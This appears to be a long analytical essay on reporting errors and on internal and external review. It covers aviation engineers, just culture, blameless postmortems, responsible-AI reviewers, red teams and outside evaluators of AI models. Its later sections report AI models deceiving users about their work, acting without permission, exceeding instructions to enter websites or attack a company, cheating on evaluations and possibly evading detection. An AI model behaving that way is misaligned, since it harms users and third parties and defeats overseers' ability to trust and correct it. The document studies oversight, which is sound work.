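Suppose that blame for an error would cost a builder *B*, and that hiding the error would bring an extra penalty *C* if anyone found out. The chance of blame is *q* if the builder reports the error, and the chance that someone discovers a hidden error is *d*. The builder also places some value, *v*, on warning other people. A builder who weighs these things will report the error if

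*qB* < *d*(*B* + *C*) + *v*, which is the same as (*q* − *d*)*B* < *dC* + *v*.

Reporting an error usually makes blame more likely, so *q* is greater than *d*. In that case, a harsher penalty for the error itself makes the builder more likely to stay silent. For example, if *q* is 50%, *d* is 10%, *B* and *C* are both 10 and *v* is 1, the left side is 4 and the right side is 2, so the builder says nothing. Doubling *B* raises the left side to 8. To encourage reports, an organisation can protect people who make them, which lowers *q*, or punish concealment more heavily, which raises *C*.

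### Aircraft engineers in three countries

Aviation is a good place to study this choice because its engineers are technical staff and the law requires them to report safety problems. They also have a lot to lose. After maintenance, a licensed engineer signs a legal statement that the aircraft is fit to fly, and can ground it by refusing to sign (Woodlock, 2022, *Arbitrators of safety and authors of law*). A Greek court convicted one engineer of manslaughter after a 2005 crash that killed 121 people. He won his appeal, but the case lasted eight years.

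*Procedural justice for all?* (Woodlock, 2022) reports a separate survey of licensed engineers in Sweden, Norway and Portugal, conducted in 2019. About 1,211 people received the questionnaire and 227 (19%) returned it. The analysis covers the 187 who worked in commercial air transport, split almost equally between the three countries.

Woodlock measured four things with sets of questions:

- perceived fairness, using Tyler's components of procedural justice, for example whether the employer gave feedback on reports within a reasonable time;
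- legitimacy, meaning support for the aviation rules and the authorities behind them;
- legal anxiety, or how often engineers worried about the legal consequences of a report for themselves, colleagues or their employer;
- how well the employer had taught them the rules.

Engineers who thought the reporting process was fair tended to support the rules (*r* = 0.49). With training, experience and legal anxiety held constant, an engineer who scored one standard deviation higher on fairness scored about 0.41 standard deviations higher on legitimacy. Legal anxiety added almost nothing to the prediction (*p* = 0.58).

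| | Sweden | Norway | Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use their employer's reporting system | 3% | 3% | 34% |
| Use it occasionally to frequently | 47.5% | 72% | 20% |
| Correlation between fairness and legitimacy | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Effect of fairness with training and anxiety held constant | 0.62 | 0.31 | Not significant |

Fairness was most strongly linked to legitimacy in Sweden. In Portugal, fairness no longer significantly predicted legitimacy once Woodlock added legal anxiety to the model. But the regressions included only about 44 Swedish and 37 Portuguese engineers. If the correlations were calculated from these same engineers, a difference as large as the one between the two countries would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

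The difference in reporting is much too large to be chance. Portuguese engineers were also five and a half times as likely as Swedish ones to worry about legal accountability when they submitted a report, even though 80% to 90% of engineers in all three countries said that their employer had an official policy of treating honest mistakes fairly. Still, 87% of Portuguese engineers agreed that people in their sector valued the rule for improving safety, compared with about 70% in the other two countries.

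Fear may still matter despite the weak result for legal anxiety. Woodlock was predicting support for the rules, and an engineer can support a rule but be too frightened to follow it. The fairness questions were also about experiences of reporting, so Woodlock treated engineers who had never reported anything as missing data. The analysis was therefore least likely to include people who had been too afraid to ever report.

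When Woodlock asked engineers why they reported problems, they ranked a professional duty to safety first, the legal requirement second and fear of punishment for not reporting last. The ranking was the same in every country, though people may prefer to give the most flattering reason. In the inequality above, *v* may be large for these engineers, so an employer might get many more reports simply by making reporting less dangerous.

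### Hypothetical offences

In *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior* (2018), Rorie, Simpson and colleagues tested Tyler's theory on people who manage environmental matters for US companies. They used a factorial survey, in which respondents read short invented stories with different details. One respondent might read about a manager whose boss orders a violation at a firm with falling profits, and another about a manager who orders the violation at a growing firm. Because the details are assigned at random, they probably cause any differences in the answers.

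Each respondent read two stories about offences and one about a company doing more than the law required. The offences were ignoring a regulator's order, mislabelling hazardous waste and releasing far more of a toxic substance into a waterway than the permit allowed. The voluntary measures were cutting emissions to 40% below the limit and adding security at a chemical store. Respondents then gave the chance, from 0% to 100%, that they would do what the manager in each story did. About 12% of the people the researchers reached logged in, and the final data covered 1,465 answers. In 38% of the answers about offences, respondents put their chance of committing the offence at 10% or more.

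The researchers could not randomise respondents' beliefs about fairness and legitimacy, so they asked about these separately. The results gave the theory little support:

| | Fairness | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a regulator's order | One of four measures predicted less offending | Two of four measures predicted less offending |
| Mislabelling waste | No effect | No effect |
| Releasing toxins | No effect | No effect |
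| Cutting emissions further | No effect | No effect |
| Adding security | One of four measures predicted more willingness | No effect |

Here "no effect" means no statistically significant effect. Rorie and colleagues suggest that fairness matters only when managers deal directly with a regulator, as they would after receiving an order. This would fit Huising's account of the radiation staff, but Rorie and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results. Two of their 20 tests of fairness reached significance, and one would be expected to do so by chance. The results on legitimacy and ignoring an order were stronger (*p* < 0.01).

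The fairness questions also measured what respondents valued, such as whether regulators should let individuals defend themselves. Tyler's theory is mostly about whether a regulator has treated people fairly, which the questions did not cover. The survey is therefore a weak test of whether a fairer reviewer would get more cooperation.

Among the clearer results, respondents were more willing to commit an offence when a supervisor asked for it than when the manager asked. They were also more willing to ignore an order if the story said the manager's company had fired somebody for similar behaviour. The researchers wondered whether professionals were reacting against harsh treatment, though the result about firing, too, was one of many.

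These answers are all stated intentions, and Rorie and colleagues did not check what anyone did at work. A respondent who says there is no chance of ignoring an order has no production target to meet that week, and may want to look honest. Woodlock's survey covered real reporting systems, but it too relied on engineers' own accounts. Better evidence comes from places that counted reports before and after changing the protection they gave.

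### Confidential reporting in aviation

In 1997 Denmark's aviation regulator had to disclose the contents of safety reports under the country's freedom of information law. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, Christensen says. In 2000 the head of the air traffic controllers' association went on national television to describe the obstacles to reporting, and Parliament then voted unanimously for a new system, which began in August 2001. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports had to use it.

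According to a guide by GAIN Working Group E, an international group of aviation safety specialists, a report from a controller goes through these steps:

1. The controller reports the event within 72 hours. Failing to report is an offence.
2. The people who handle the report keep the controller's name secret. Disclosing it is also an offence.
3. Investigators at Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, decide how urgent the report is. If two aircraft came too close together, they study radar and voice recordings and interview the controllers.
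4. They finish within ten weeks and recommend changes to prevent similar events.
5. The controller hears back when the report arrives and when the analysis ends. Other controllers learn about the case at briefings, and the regulator publishes statistics without names.

This arrangement lowers *q* and raises *C*. The protection does not cover accidents, sabotage or negligence due to substance abuse, and a controller who misses the 72-hour deadline loses it.

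In the first year, reports from controllers rose from 15 to 980, but most of the new reports described kinds of events that controllers had not reported before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together, a fairer comparison, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) adds that reports about flight operations, mostly from pilots, rose by more than 75%.

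Denmark made reporting compulsory, protected those who reported, hired investigators and ran an information campaign, so any of these could have caused the increase. But the earlier fall in reports followed a loss of confidentiality alone. In the Netherlands, three controllers were prosecuted over a 1998 incident in which an airliner had to abandon its take-off because a jumbo jet was crossing the runway. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them, yet reports from Dutch controllers fell by 50%, as Moxon reported for FlightGlobal. Together these cases are fairly good evidence that fear of exposure suppresses reports, even when the likely penalty is small.

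It is harder to show that the extra reports made flying safer. They helped the Danish regulator trace many runway incursions (an aircraft or vehicle on a runway when it should not be) to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout. The regulator ran a safety campaign in late 2002. Runway incursions in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell each year to 9 in 2006.

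The rise in 2003 may have come from pilots paying more attention to the problem. The later fall is encouraging because the system as a whole still received roughly 3,700 reports a year, so a general loss of interest in reporting would not explain it. Private pilots may still have become less willing to report incursions in particular.

### Just culture

Confidential reporting controls who sees a report, while a "just culture" policy covers how an employer treats the person who made the mistake. Under such a policy, employers do not punish honest errors but can still punish recklessness and deliberate harm. EU law has required aviation organisations to adopt just culture rules since 2015.

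The GAIN guide reproduces a set of questions by James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, for deciding which kind of act an employer is dealing with:

1. Did the person intend both the act and the harm? If so, it may be sabotage, which is a matter for the police.
2. Had they taken alcohol or drugs, and was there a medical reason?
3. Did they knowingly break a safety procedure? If so, was the procedure available, workable and correct?
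4. Could an equally competent and motivated colleague have made the same mistake in the same situation?
5. Do they have a history of unsafe acts? If so, they may need training or counselling.

If an engineer tightens a bolt to the wrong setting because the manual is out of date, colleagues using the same manual would probably have done the same, so the employer should correct the manual rather than discipline the engineer. An engineer who signs for an inspection without doing it has knowingly broken a procedure. The employer would want to know whether the schedule left time for inspections, and if it did, could reasonably discipline the engineer.

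Between these cases, the result depends heavily on who answers the questions. A manager who set an impossible schedule has a reason to call the engineer reckless. The GAIN guide recommends separating the people who collect reports from those who can discipline staff, and having colleagues judge whether they might have made the same mistake.

An employer also cannot promise immunity from criminal law, which each country sets for itself. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020) found that 11 member states had not appointed the body meant to protect people who report. In small organisations, colleagues could sometimes guess from the details who had made an anonymous report.

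Reports to the EU's central database rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019. The accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the rules took effect. The European Commission concludes that the rules probably contributed to the fall, but it could not separate their effect from other factors that make flying safer. The rate had already been falling since 2014, the year before the rules applied. The increase in reports is better established, although air traffic was also growing.

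More reports help only if somebody has time to study them. Some member states told the Commission that collecting and processing reports left little time for analysis and follow-up. curl's maintainers had the same problem with accurate bug reports.

### Blameless reviews in software

Software companies have adapted these ideas for outages and other failures. John Allspaw, then an engineering manager at the online marketplace Etsy, helped to popularise the "blameless postmortem" in 2012, and Google uses a similar process. Suppose an engineer deletes customer data because she thinks she is working on a test system. A typical review has five steps:

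1. The team restores the service and saves the logs and messages.
2. The engineer and her colleagues write a timeline of what each person saw and did, and why it seemed sensible then.
3. They meet to discuss what made the mistake possible. Perhaps the test system and the real one looked identical on her screen, and the backup had been failing for weeks.
4. They agree on repairs, each with an owner and a deadline.
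5. They share the written review with other teams.

If the company had fired the engineer on the first day, she would have had little reason to explain how the two systems looked to her, and she might have been the only one who knew. The next person could then easily have made the same mistake.

The engineer's protection is much weaker than a Danish air traffic controller's because it depends on a company's promise. Her manager will know what she did and may remember it when deciding on promotions. Removing her name from the document does little to hide her identity in a team of six. A court or regulator may also be able to demand the document.

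There is also much less evidence that these reviews work. Software companies rarely publish how many mistakes their engineers reported before and after adopting the reviews. Forsgren and colleagues' surveys linked better software delivery to a workplace culture in which, among other things, people were not punished for reporting bad news. But successful teams may find it easier to forgive mistakes. A company could learn more by counting how many of the agreed repairs its teams finish and how often the same kind of failure happens again.

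### When more reports are a good sign

A manager who sees the number of reports rise may think that the organisation is getting worse. But the number of reports depends on how many faults there are and on what share of them people report. In this invented example, the company with more reports also has more faults, but it is in a better position to deal with them:

| | Faults | Share reported | Reports | Faults still hidden |
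|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| Company B | 60 | 25% | 15 | 45 |

Accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied companies whose employees could report misconduct, such as accounting fraud and harassment, through hotlines and websites run by NAVEX, a firm that sells reporting systems. They published the study in 2020, and Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* describes a 2018 version. They measured how much a company used its system by how many employees made reports, how much information they gave and how often managers followed up. An increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 9.1% less money paid in settlements. The association was stronger over three years.

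Welch (2021) concludes in the slides *Value of Compliance Data* that companies that use their systems actively can deal with problems "before they become lawsuits and fines". This is plausible, but the correlation does not establish it. Good managers may both encourage reports and treat people well enough to avoid lawsuits. The companies with the most active systems also tended to be smaller, older and more profitable, and they may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

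Lawsuits and fines are also an imperfect measure of wrongdoing. A company might have fewer of them because it solved its problems, or because it learned about complaints early and persuaded people not to sue. Harassment and fraud differ from technical faults because the person who reports them is usually accusing somebody else, and an engineer who reports her own mistake has more to fear.

The study is still good evidence against treating many reports as a sign of a bad company. It does not show that more reports are always better, and a manager who rewarded teams for the number of reports would probably get many trivial ones. NAVEX's *2025 Whistleblowing and Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2025) counts 2.15 million reports from organisations with nearly 70 million employees, or about three per 100 employees. But it includes only organisations with at least ten reports, so it leaves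 out many organisations where people may be afraid to speak.

An organisation needs a second source of information about faults to find out what share of them people report. Inspectors could look for faults in a random sample of work and then check how many the builders had already reported.

### Whether protection removes accountability

The main objection to these arrangements is that people will take less care if they know nobody will punish them. The GAIN guide quotes a standard legal argument for punishing negligence, which is that the threat of a penalty gives people a reason to think before they act. It also quotes the reply that a penalty cannot deter someone from taking a risk they are unaware of. The reply seems too strong, because people who fear a penalty may check for risks they would otherwise have missed.

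Punishment also discourages people from reporting errors. Suppose builders make 100 errors a year and report 80% of them when they are protected from punishment, which leaves 20 hidden. If punishment prevents 10 errors but halves the reporting rate to 40%, 54 errors stay hidden. Punishment would have to prevent two thirds of all errors to bring the hidden total back to 20. An organisation might still prefer punishment if even a first error would be disastrous and care prevents most errors, but care is unlikely to prevent most errors where they come mainly from confusing manuals or badly designed systems.

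Protection still leaves staff accountable in several ways. Danish controllers must report or face a penalty, and reckless engineers can lose their jobs under a just culture policy. Blameless reviews assign repairs to named people. Not all staff want complete immunity. Almost all the engineers in Woodlock's survey thought employers should treat people justly when they report errors. But only 29.5% of the Swedish engineers strongly agreed that employers should never punish a reported violation, compared with just over half in Norway and Portugal.

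Secrecy is a more serious problem for accountability than leniency. Denmark's system protects controllers from the press, but the press also cannot read the reports to find out whether Naviair ignored a warning, and statistics without names will not show this either. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing what each organisation learned and changed in response, without naming the people who reported.

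## Safety and ethics reviewers employed by the company

Blameless reviews start after something has gone wrong, but many technology companies also employ responsible-AI specialists, red teams and safety testers to find problems before a launch. Although these reviewers and the product team work for the same company, the product team succeeds by launching on time and gaining users or revenue, while reviewers succeed by preventing harm, which is hard to demonstrate at a performance review.

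Internal reviewers can see a product before release and usually get more information than outsiders would. But they depend on the company for pay and promotion, and they may have to ask a more powerful colleague to delay a launch.

### When a finding threatens a launch

A reviewer normally tells the product team about a problem first. The product manager controls the schedule and often the budget, so she can have it fixed quickly if she wants to. If she refuses, the reviewer has to turn to a senior manager, who can delay the launch, remove the risky feature or accept the risk.

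Suppose a two-week delay would cost a company $2 million and remove a flaw that has a 5% chance of costing it $60 million. The expected loss from the flaw is $3 million, so the company should delay. But the delay would make the product manager miss her quarterly target, and without it there is a 95% chance that nobody would notice the flaw. An executive responsible for the whole company has better reasons to listen to a reviewer who recommends the delay.

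Now suppose users would bear $40 million of the $60 million. The company's own expected loss falls to $1 million, so the executive also has a financial reason to launch. Taking a dispute to senior managers can therefore protect the company from its product teams, but it protects outsiders much less reliably.

### Interviews with responsible-AI staff

Two interview studies describe how these disputes went before AI companies had their current safety procedures. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations, conducted mostly in late 2019. Fourteen worked on responsible AI on their own rather than in a team, and 11 did the work as volunteers on top of their official jobs. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former responsible-AI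 staff at technology companies.

Ali and colleagues' interviewees found most product teams agreeable, but these teams could still leave an ethical problem in the product. One interviewee said that nobody had opposed her suggestions, but teams would tell her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch". Another said that sometimes no vice president would support his team if an ethical problem got in the way of a launch.

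Ali and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. That figure doesn't show how often clients ignore auditors, since an auditor with one rejected recommendation out of fifty would count too.

Teams often consulted reviewers too late, after training a model and shortly before releasing it, when a serious objection meant rushed work or a missed deadline. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined at the design stage. One thought early involvement would remove most of the anger, and wondered why teams came to ethics review so late. Teams may wait partly because they expect an objection and so have little reason to ask for one early.

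Reviewers also found it hard to say what a product had to achieve. When one reviewer recommended tools for comparing a model's performance across groups of people, engineers asked him whether the threshold was 80% or 85%, and he often had no answer. Their complaint was fair, because they could not plan their work without a set standard.

Reviewers struggled when managers demanded proof. One intern's team had to show that a company would lose more money by leaving a feature alone than by slowing its growth. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there, so growth came first. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed also complained that they had no measure of what their work achieved, although some thought misleading measures were a bigger threat than missing ones.

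With little formal authority, reviewers relied on persuasion:

- One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams, "I'm here to help you make a better product".
- Another found out which person on a team had the most influence before he presented his results.
- An employee circulated screenshots of an algorithm's bad results among important colleagues.
- Some asked in meetings what would happen if the investigative news organisation ProPublica found out.

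These tactics resemble those of the radiation staff at Eastern and share the weakness of depending on particular people. Technology companies often reorganise their teams. The intern had three bosses in three months, and reviewers lost relationships that had taken time to build. Reviewers also worked most closely with teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on teams that did not. This is an understandable use of their time, but those teams may have needed review most.

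The work could put heavy personal pressure on reviewers. A man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to be the one who found a serious problem just before or after a launch, and he saw no protection for himself if he spoke up. Many of Ali and colleagues' interviewees thought people from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees had left their organisations by October 2020, though the researchers do not say why.

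Both studies recruited participants partly through referrals, and neither sample is representative. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. People with the most to fear may therefore be missing, while people with grievances may have been keener to talk. The accounts also come mostly from reviewers. One of the few interviewees who built products, a director at a large technology company, said he had never needed the fairness team and that a small team could not audit every product. His point about the team's size is reasonable, but academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

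Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about this work. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but a team unknown to product managers is unlikely to delay many launches.

### How red teams hand over findings

A red team has an advantage over most ethics reviewers because it can show builders their product failing. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how Microsoft's red team imitates real attacks on a whole product, including both the AI model and the software around it.

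Engineers can act on a red team's finding only if they can reproduce it, so a useful report describes what the testers did and how the product responded. It also estimates how much harm could follow. Someone then has to be responsible for the fix. Assigning that responsibility can be difficult with AI products, because the best place for the fix may be the model, a filter around it or the permissions the product gives it, and a different team may control each. The red team should test the product again after the fix, since it may stop the exact failure in the report but not close variants of it.

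Microsoft's red team wrote the company's account, so it is a better source on how the work goes than on how much safer the products became. The team acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current AI red teaming is effective. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed recent cases and research in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) and found that the term covers many different practices. They think companies may use red teaming effectively internally, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Outsiders learn little from a statement that a red team tested a product unless they also know what the team looked for and what the builders fixed.

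Some security teams run joint exercises, often called purple teaming, in which attackers explain what they are doing and defenders adjust their protections as they go. This should reduce two of the problems in earlier sections, because defenders get the findings immediately and the attackers help with the repair. But these exercises don't test how defenders would cope with a surprise attack, since they know one is coming.

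Two of the software studies come close to testing whether joint exercises help. The team that Türpe and colleagues studied fixed most of its vulnerabilities only after a workshop with the testers, and the engineers in Tuladhar and colleagues' study became more interested in security after seeing demonstration attacks. Neither study had a comparison team, so the benefit of joint exercises is plausible but not well established.

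### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns during internal tests. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had planned to launch the model in October. It was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

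Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, and not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

OpenAI had slowed the release of an earlier model, Astra, the month before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in that case the company was following its preparedness framework, which sets out which dangerous abilities require extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* later confirmed that the model met the framework's "Critical" threshold, meaning that with suitable tools and access it could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them with little human direction.

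| | Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Decision made public | August 2026 | September 2026 |
| Concern | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Deception and acting without permission |
| Standard | A threshold in a written framework | A "bar" for safety and alignment |
| Result | Slower development, then stronger safeguards for release | No release |

The standard for the first decision is much clearer. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press report, reports that Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". Outsiders can get some idea of where the bar was by comparing the model with the previous one, but they can't tell how large a decline OpenAI would have tolerated.

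It is also unclear who had the authority to stop the release. Zeff and Beaumont attribute the decision to OpenAI as a company. Jain explained it publicly, but this does not show that her team could have blocked the launch if executives had disagreed. The safety team may have vetoed the release, or executives may have taken its advice.

It is also unclear how the model's builders reacted, and Beaumont quotes none of them. The researchers who raised the concerns could have been safety testers, engineers who had worked on the model, or both. If the builders themselves asked for the delay, the case offers little evidence about how a reviewer overcomes resistance.

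The head of one engineering team did publicly support a different delay. When OpenAI postponed releasing a model for public download, Aidan Clark, the vice president in charge of the team, wrote that "capability wise, we think the model is phenomenal" but that it needed more time, according to Samaa TV. However, a vice president has obvious reasons to support a delay in public, whatever the team thinks.

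The decision probably hurt OpenAI, which gave up a more capable product. It is still a fairly easy test of internal review, because customers do not want a model that misleads them about its work, so the safety team's concern was also about product quality. A flaw that harmed only non-customers would be a harder test.

The company was also under outside pressure. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Rakova and colleagues' interviewees said that their organisations mostly acted on responsible AI when the press or regulators pushed them. That may also be true here, in which case the company might have responded differently to the same test results without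 this pressure.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The August case supports this worry. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI was already rewriting the framework that had required the slowdown. The company had good reasons to update it, since most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. But a company that writes its own standard can relax that standard when a valuable model fails it. OpenAI could reassure outsiders by publishing every change with its reasons and judging models already under review against the old version.

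### Whether AI staff want more restraint

Some AI staff seem to want more caution than their employers have shown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on Axios conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees also feared executives would put profit before safety.

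If this is right, some AI engineers, like the junior surgeons in the hospitals Kellogg studied, may want a limit that their seniors resist. The usual account, in which engineers want to ship and reviewers want to wait, would then be incomplete.

The report is good evidence that such doubts exist, but it cannot show how common they are, because worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented people do. If two companies had 5,000 technical staff between them and only 2% held this view, a reporter could still find 100 people to describe it. Some of Mills's sources also worked outside the two companies.

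Public statements suggest that staff and executives may disagree less than the sources implied. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for slower development and praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Staff may agree with these statements but still doubt that executives will act on them when a competitor is about to launch.

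An engineer who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may still oppose outside oversight, because she wants her own team to make that decision or distrusts auditors who have never trained a model. A useful survey would therefore ask separately whether the company should hold models back, who should decide, and what the respondent would be willing to show an outside reviewer such as METR. It would be anonymous and cover all technical staff.

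### Review before release may be too late

Staff at the two companies have also debated whether to keep the strongest future models for internal use only. A review held just before public release would not cover such a model, though the company's engineers might use it every day. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed an early stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

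On the day the GPT-6.1 Astra decision became public, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed review at a much earlier stage. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those that aviation and nuclear power companies produce. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that matching their rigor is difficult for AI models.

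The company's later *Managing frontier AI risk* divides its safety work into three stages. Researchers first contain a model in an isolated environment. When staff begin to use it, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. When the public gets access, the company adds protections against misuse and misalignment on a larger scale.

Many of Ali and colleagues' interviewees wanted earlier review, and a safety case would also shift the burden of proof. The intern's team had to prove that a feature was harmful before anyone would slow it down. Under a safety case, the builders have to argue that continuing is safe, and missing evidence counts against them. But compliance may be only nominal if the people who want to continue training also write and approve the safety case, since they may produce a long, well-organised argument for a decision they have already made.

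### Advice or a veto

An adviser can only recommend a change, while a reviewer with a veto can stop a release. Builders may be more open with an adviser, who cannot block the launch if they admit a problem. But they can also ignore the advice, so an adviser who depends on their goodwill may soften a warning, as some biosafety officers said they did.

Giving reviewers a veto makes their findings much harder to ignore, but it also gives engineers a reason to hide problems. Suppose a product has 100 problems. If the reviewer can only give advice, engineers disclose 80 and fix 40% of those, or 32. If the reviewer has a veto, they disclose only 50 but have to fix 90%, or 45. With these invented numbers, the veto gets more problems fixed unless engineers disclose fewer than 36.

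The loss of candour matters less if reviewers can find problems for themselves. Even if the builders said nothing, a red team with full access to a model might find 40 of the 100 problems, and a veto would then get 36 of them fixed. An ethics reviewer who asks how a team collected its data has to rely on the team's answers. This is a reason to give a veto first to reviewers who can run their own tests, and to be more careful about giving one to reviewers who get most of their information from talking to builders.

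A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies with a version of this system. Every product went through an impact assessment at the start of development, and a committee had to approve sensitive uses. Interviewees usually liked the arrangement, but they were mostly reviewers, and the people building the products might have described it differently.

Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop at a machine learning conference, where several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to the board, to be able to veto an AI system. These groups thought the most important feature of a veto was that nobody could overrule it. This would protect reviewers from commercial pressure, but nobody could correct a mistaken veto, which does far more harm than a mistaken comment on a piece of code. Mistakes would also be more frequent if many people held a veto.

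An appeal to a board committee would be a reasonable compromise, as long as the committee had to give written reasons for overruling a reviewer and the product manager could not influence the reviewer's pay. The reviewer would still work for the company, and the board would still have a financial interest in the launch.

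## Outside evaluators at AI companies

Outside evaluators can in one respect speak more freely than an AI company's own safety staff, because the company doesn't control their promotions. But they rely on it for almost everything they need to do their work. Until recently, most of them tested a nearly finished model for a few weeks before its release. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting small outside teams work inside their offices.

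### What evaluators need and what companies fear

An evaluator needs four things from the people who build a model:

- the model itself, ideally with its written reasoning visible and some safeguards switched off;
- enough time to test it;
- records, such as training data, earlier test results and logs of how staff use the model;
- explanations from people who know what the records mean.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that testing the final model is not enough. Apollo notes that models in internal use also pose a danger, and that much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider cannot examine by testing the model. A model may also realise that it is being tested, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret.

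Apollo cites an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Apollo, the problem arose too early in development for tests of the final model to catch it. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do embedded evaluations, but the argument is sound for any model that staff use before the public does.

Companies worry about leaks, legal exposure, delay and bad publicity. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of training and computing power are commercially sensitive. Evaluators can also have security problems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, lists two from 2026 in its *Updates*. Attackers stole a key to public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing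 sensitive.

Outside tests can also go wrong. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents at two outside testing partners in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a cybersecurity test. Such tests sometimes use lowered safeguards to find out what a model can do. A company may also fear that a written finding will become evidence in a lawsuit, or that answering evaluators' questions will occupy its engineers just before a launch.

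Some of these fears justify keeping information from the public but not from the evaluator. The public can learn whether a model is dangerous without knowing a secret training method. But withholding a bad test result because it is embarrassing protects only the company.

### Testing shortly before release

In April 2025, METR published a preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. It had received access three weeks before their release, and complained that it had tested them in a relatively short time with only simple supporting software. It expected more work to reveal greater abilities. A rushed test is much more likely to miss an ability a model has than to find one it lacks, so a lack of time tends to make models look safer than they are.

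OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveyed AI companies, that outside testers had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates. This is compatible with METR's complaint, because testers can have several versions of a model and still have too little time to study them.

METR had more to work with in June 2026, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version with fewer restrictions, the model's unedited reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. Even so, METR could not get a reliable measure of the model's abilities. It tried to estimate the length of software task, in hours of human work, that the model could complete half the time. But the model cheated unusually often, and the estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating:

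| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared, which helped more in this case than METR's own test.

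OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of METR's evaluation. METR says it had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and that their review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", though it called it an excellent step forward.

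METR also explained why future evaluations would need deeper access. OpenAI had told it about incidents in which the model misbehaved fairly openly, and METR found this reassuring because it suggested that the company would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model appeared to misbehave less, it might be better behaved or it might have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator could not tell which by testing the model before release.

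Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 got a similar review in September. METR (2026) used scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR signed off on the final text. This approach takes much less time than testing everything again, but its reliability depends on the company's answers.

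### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

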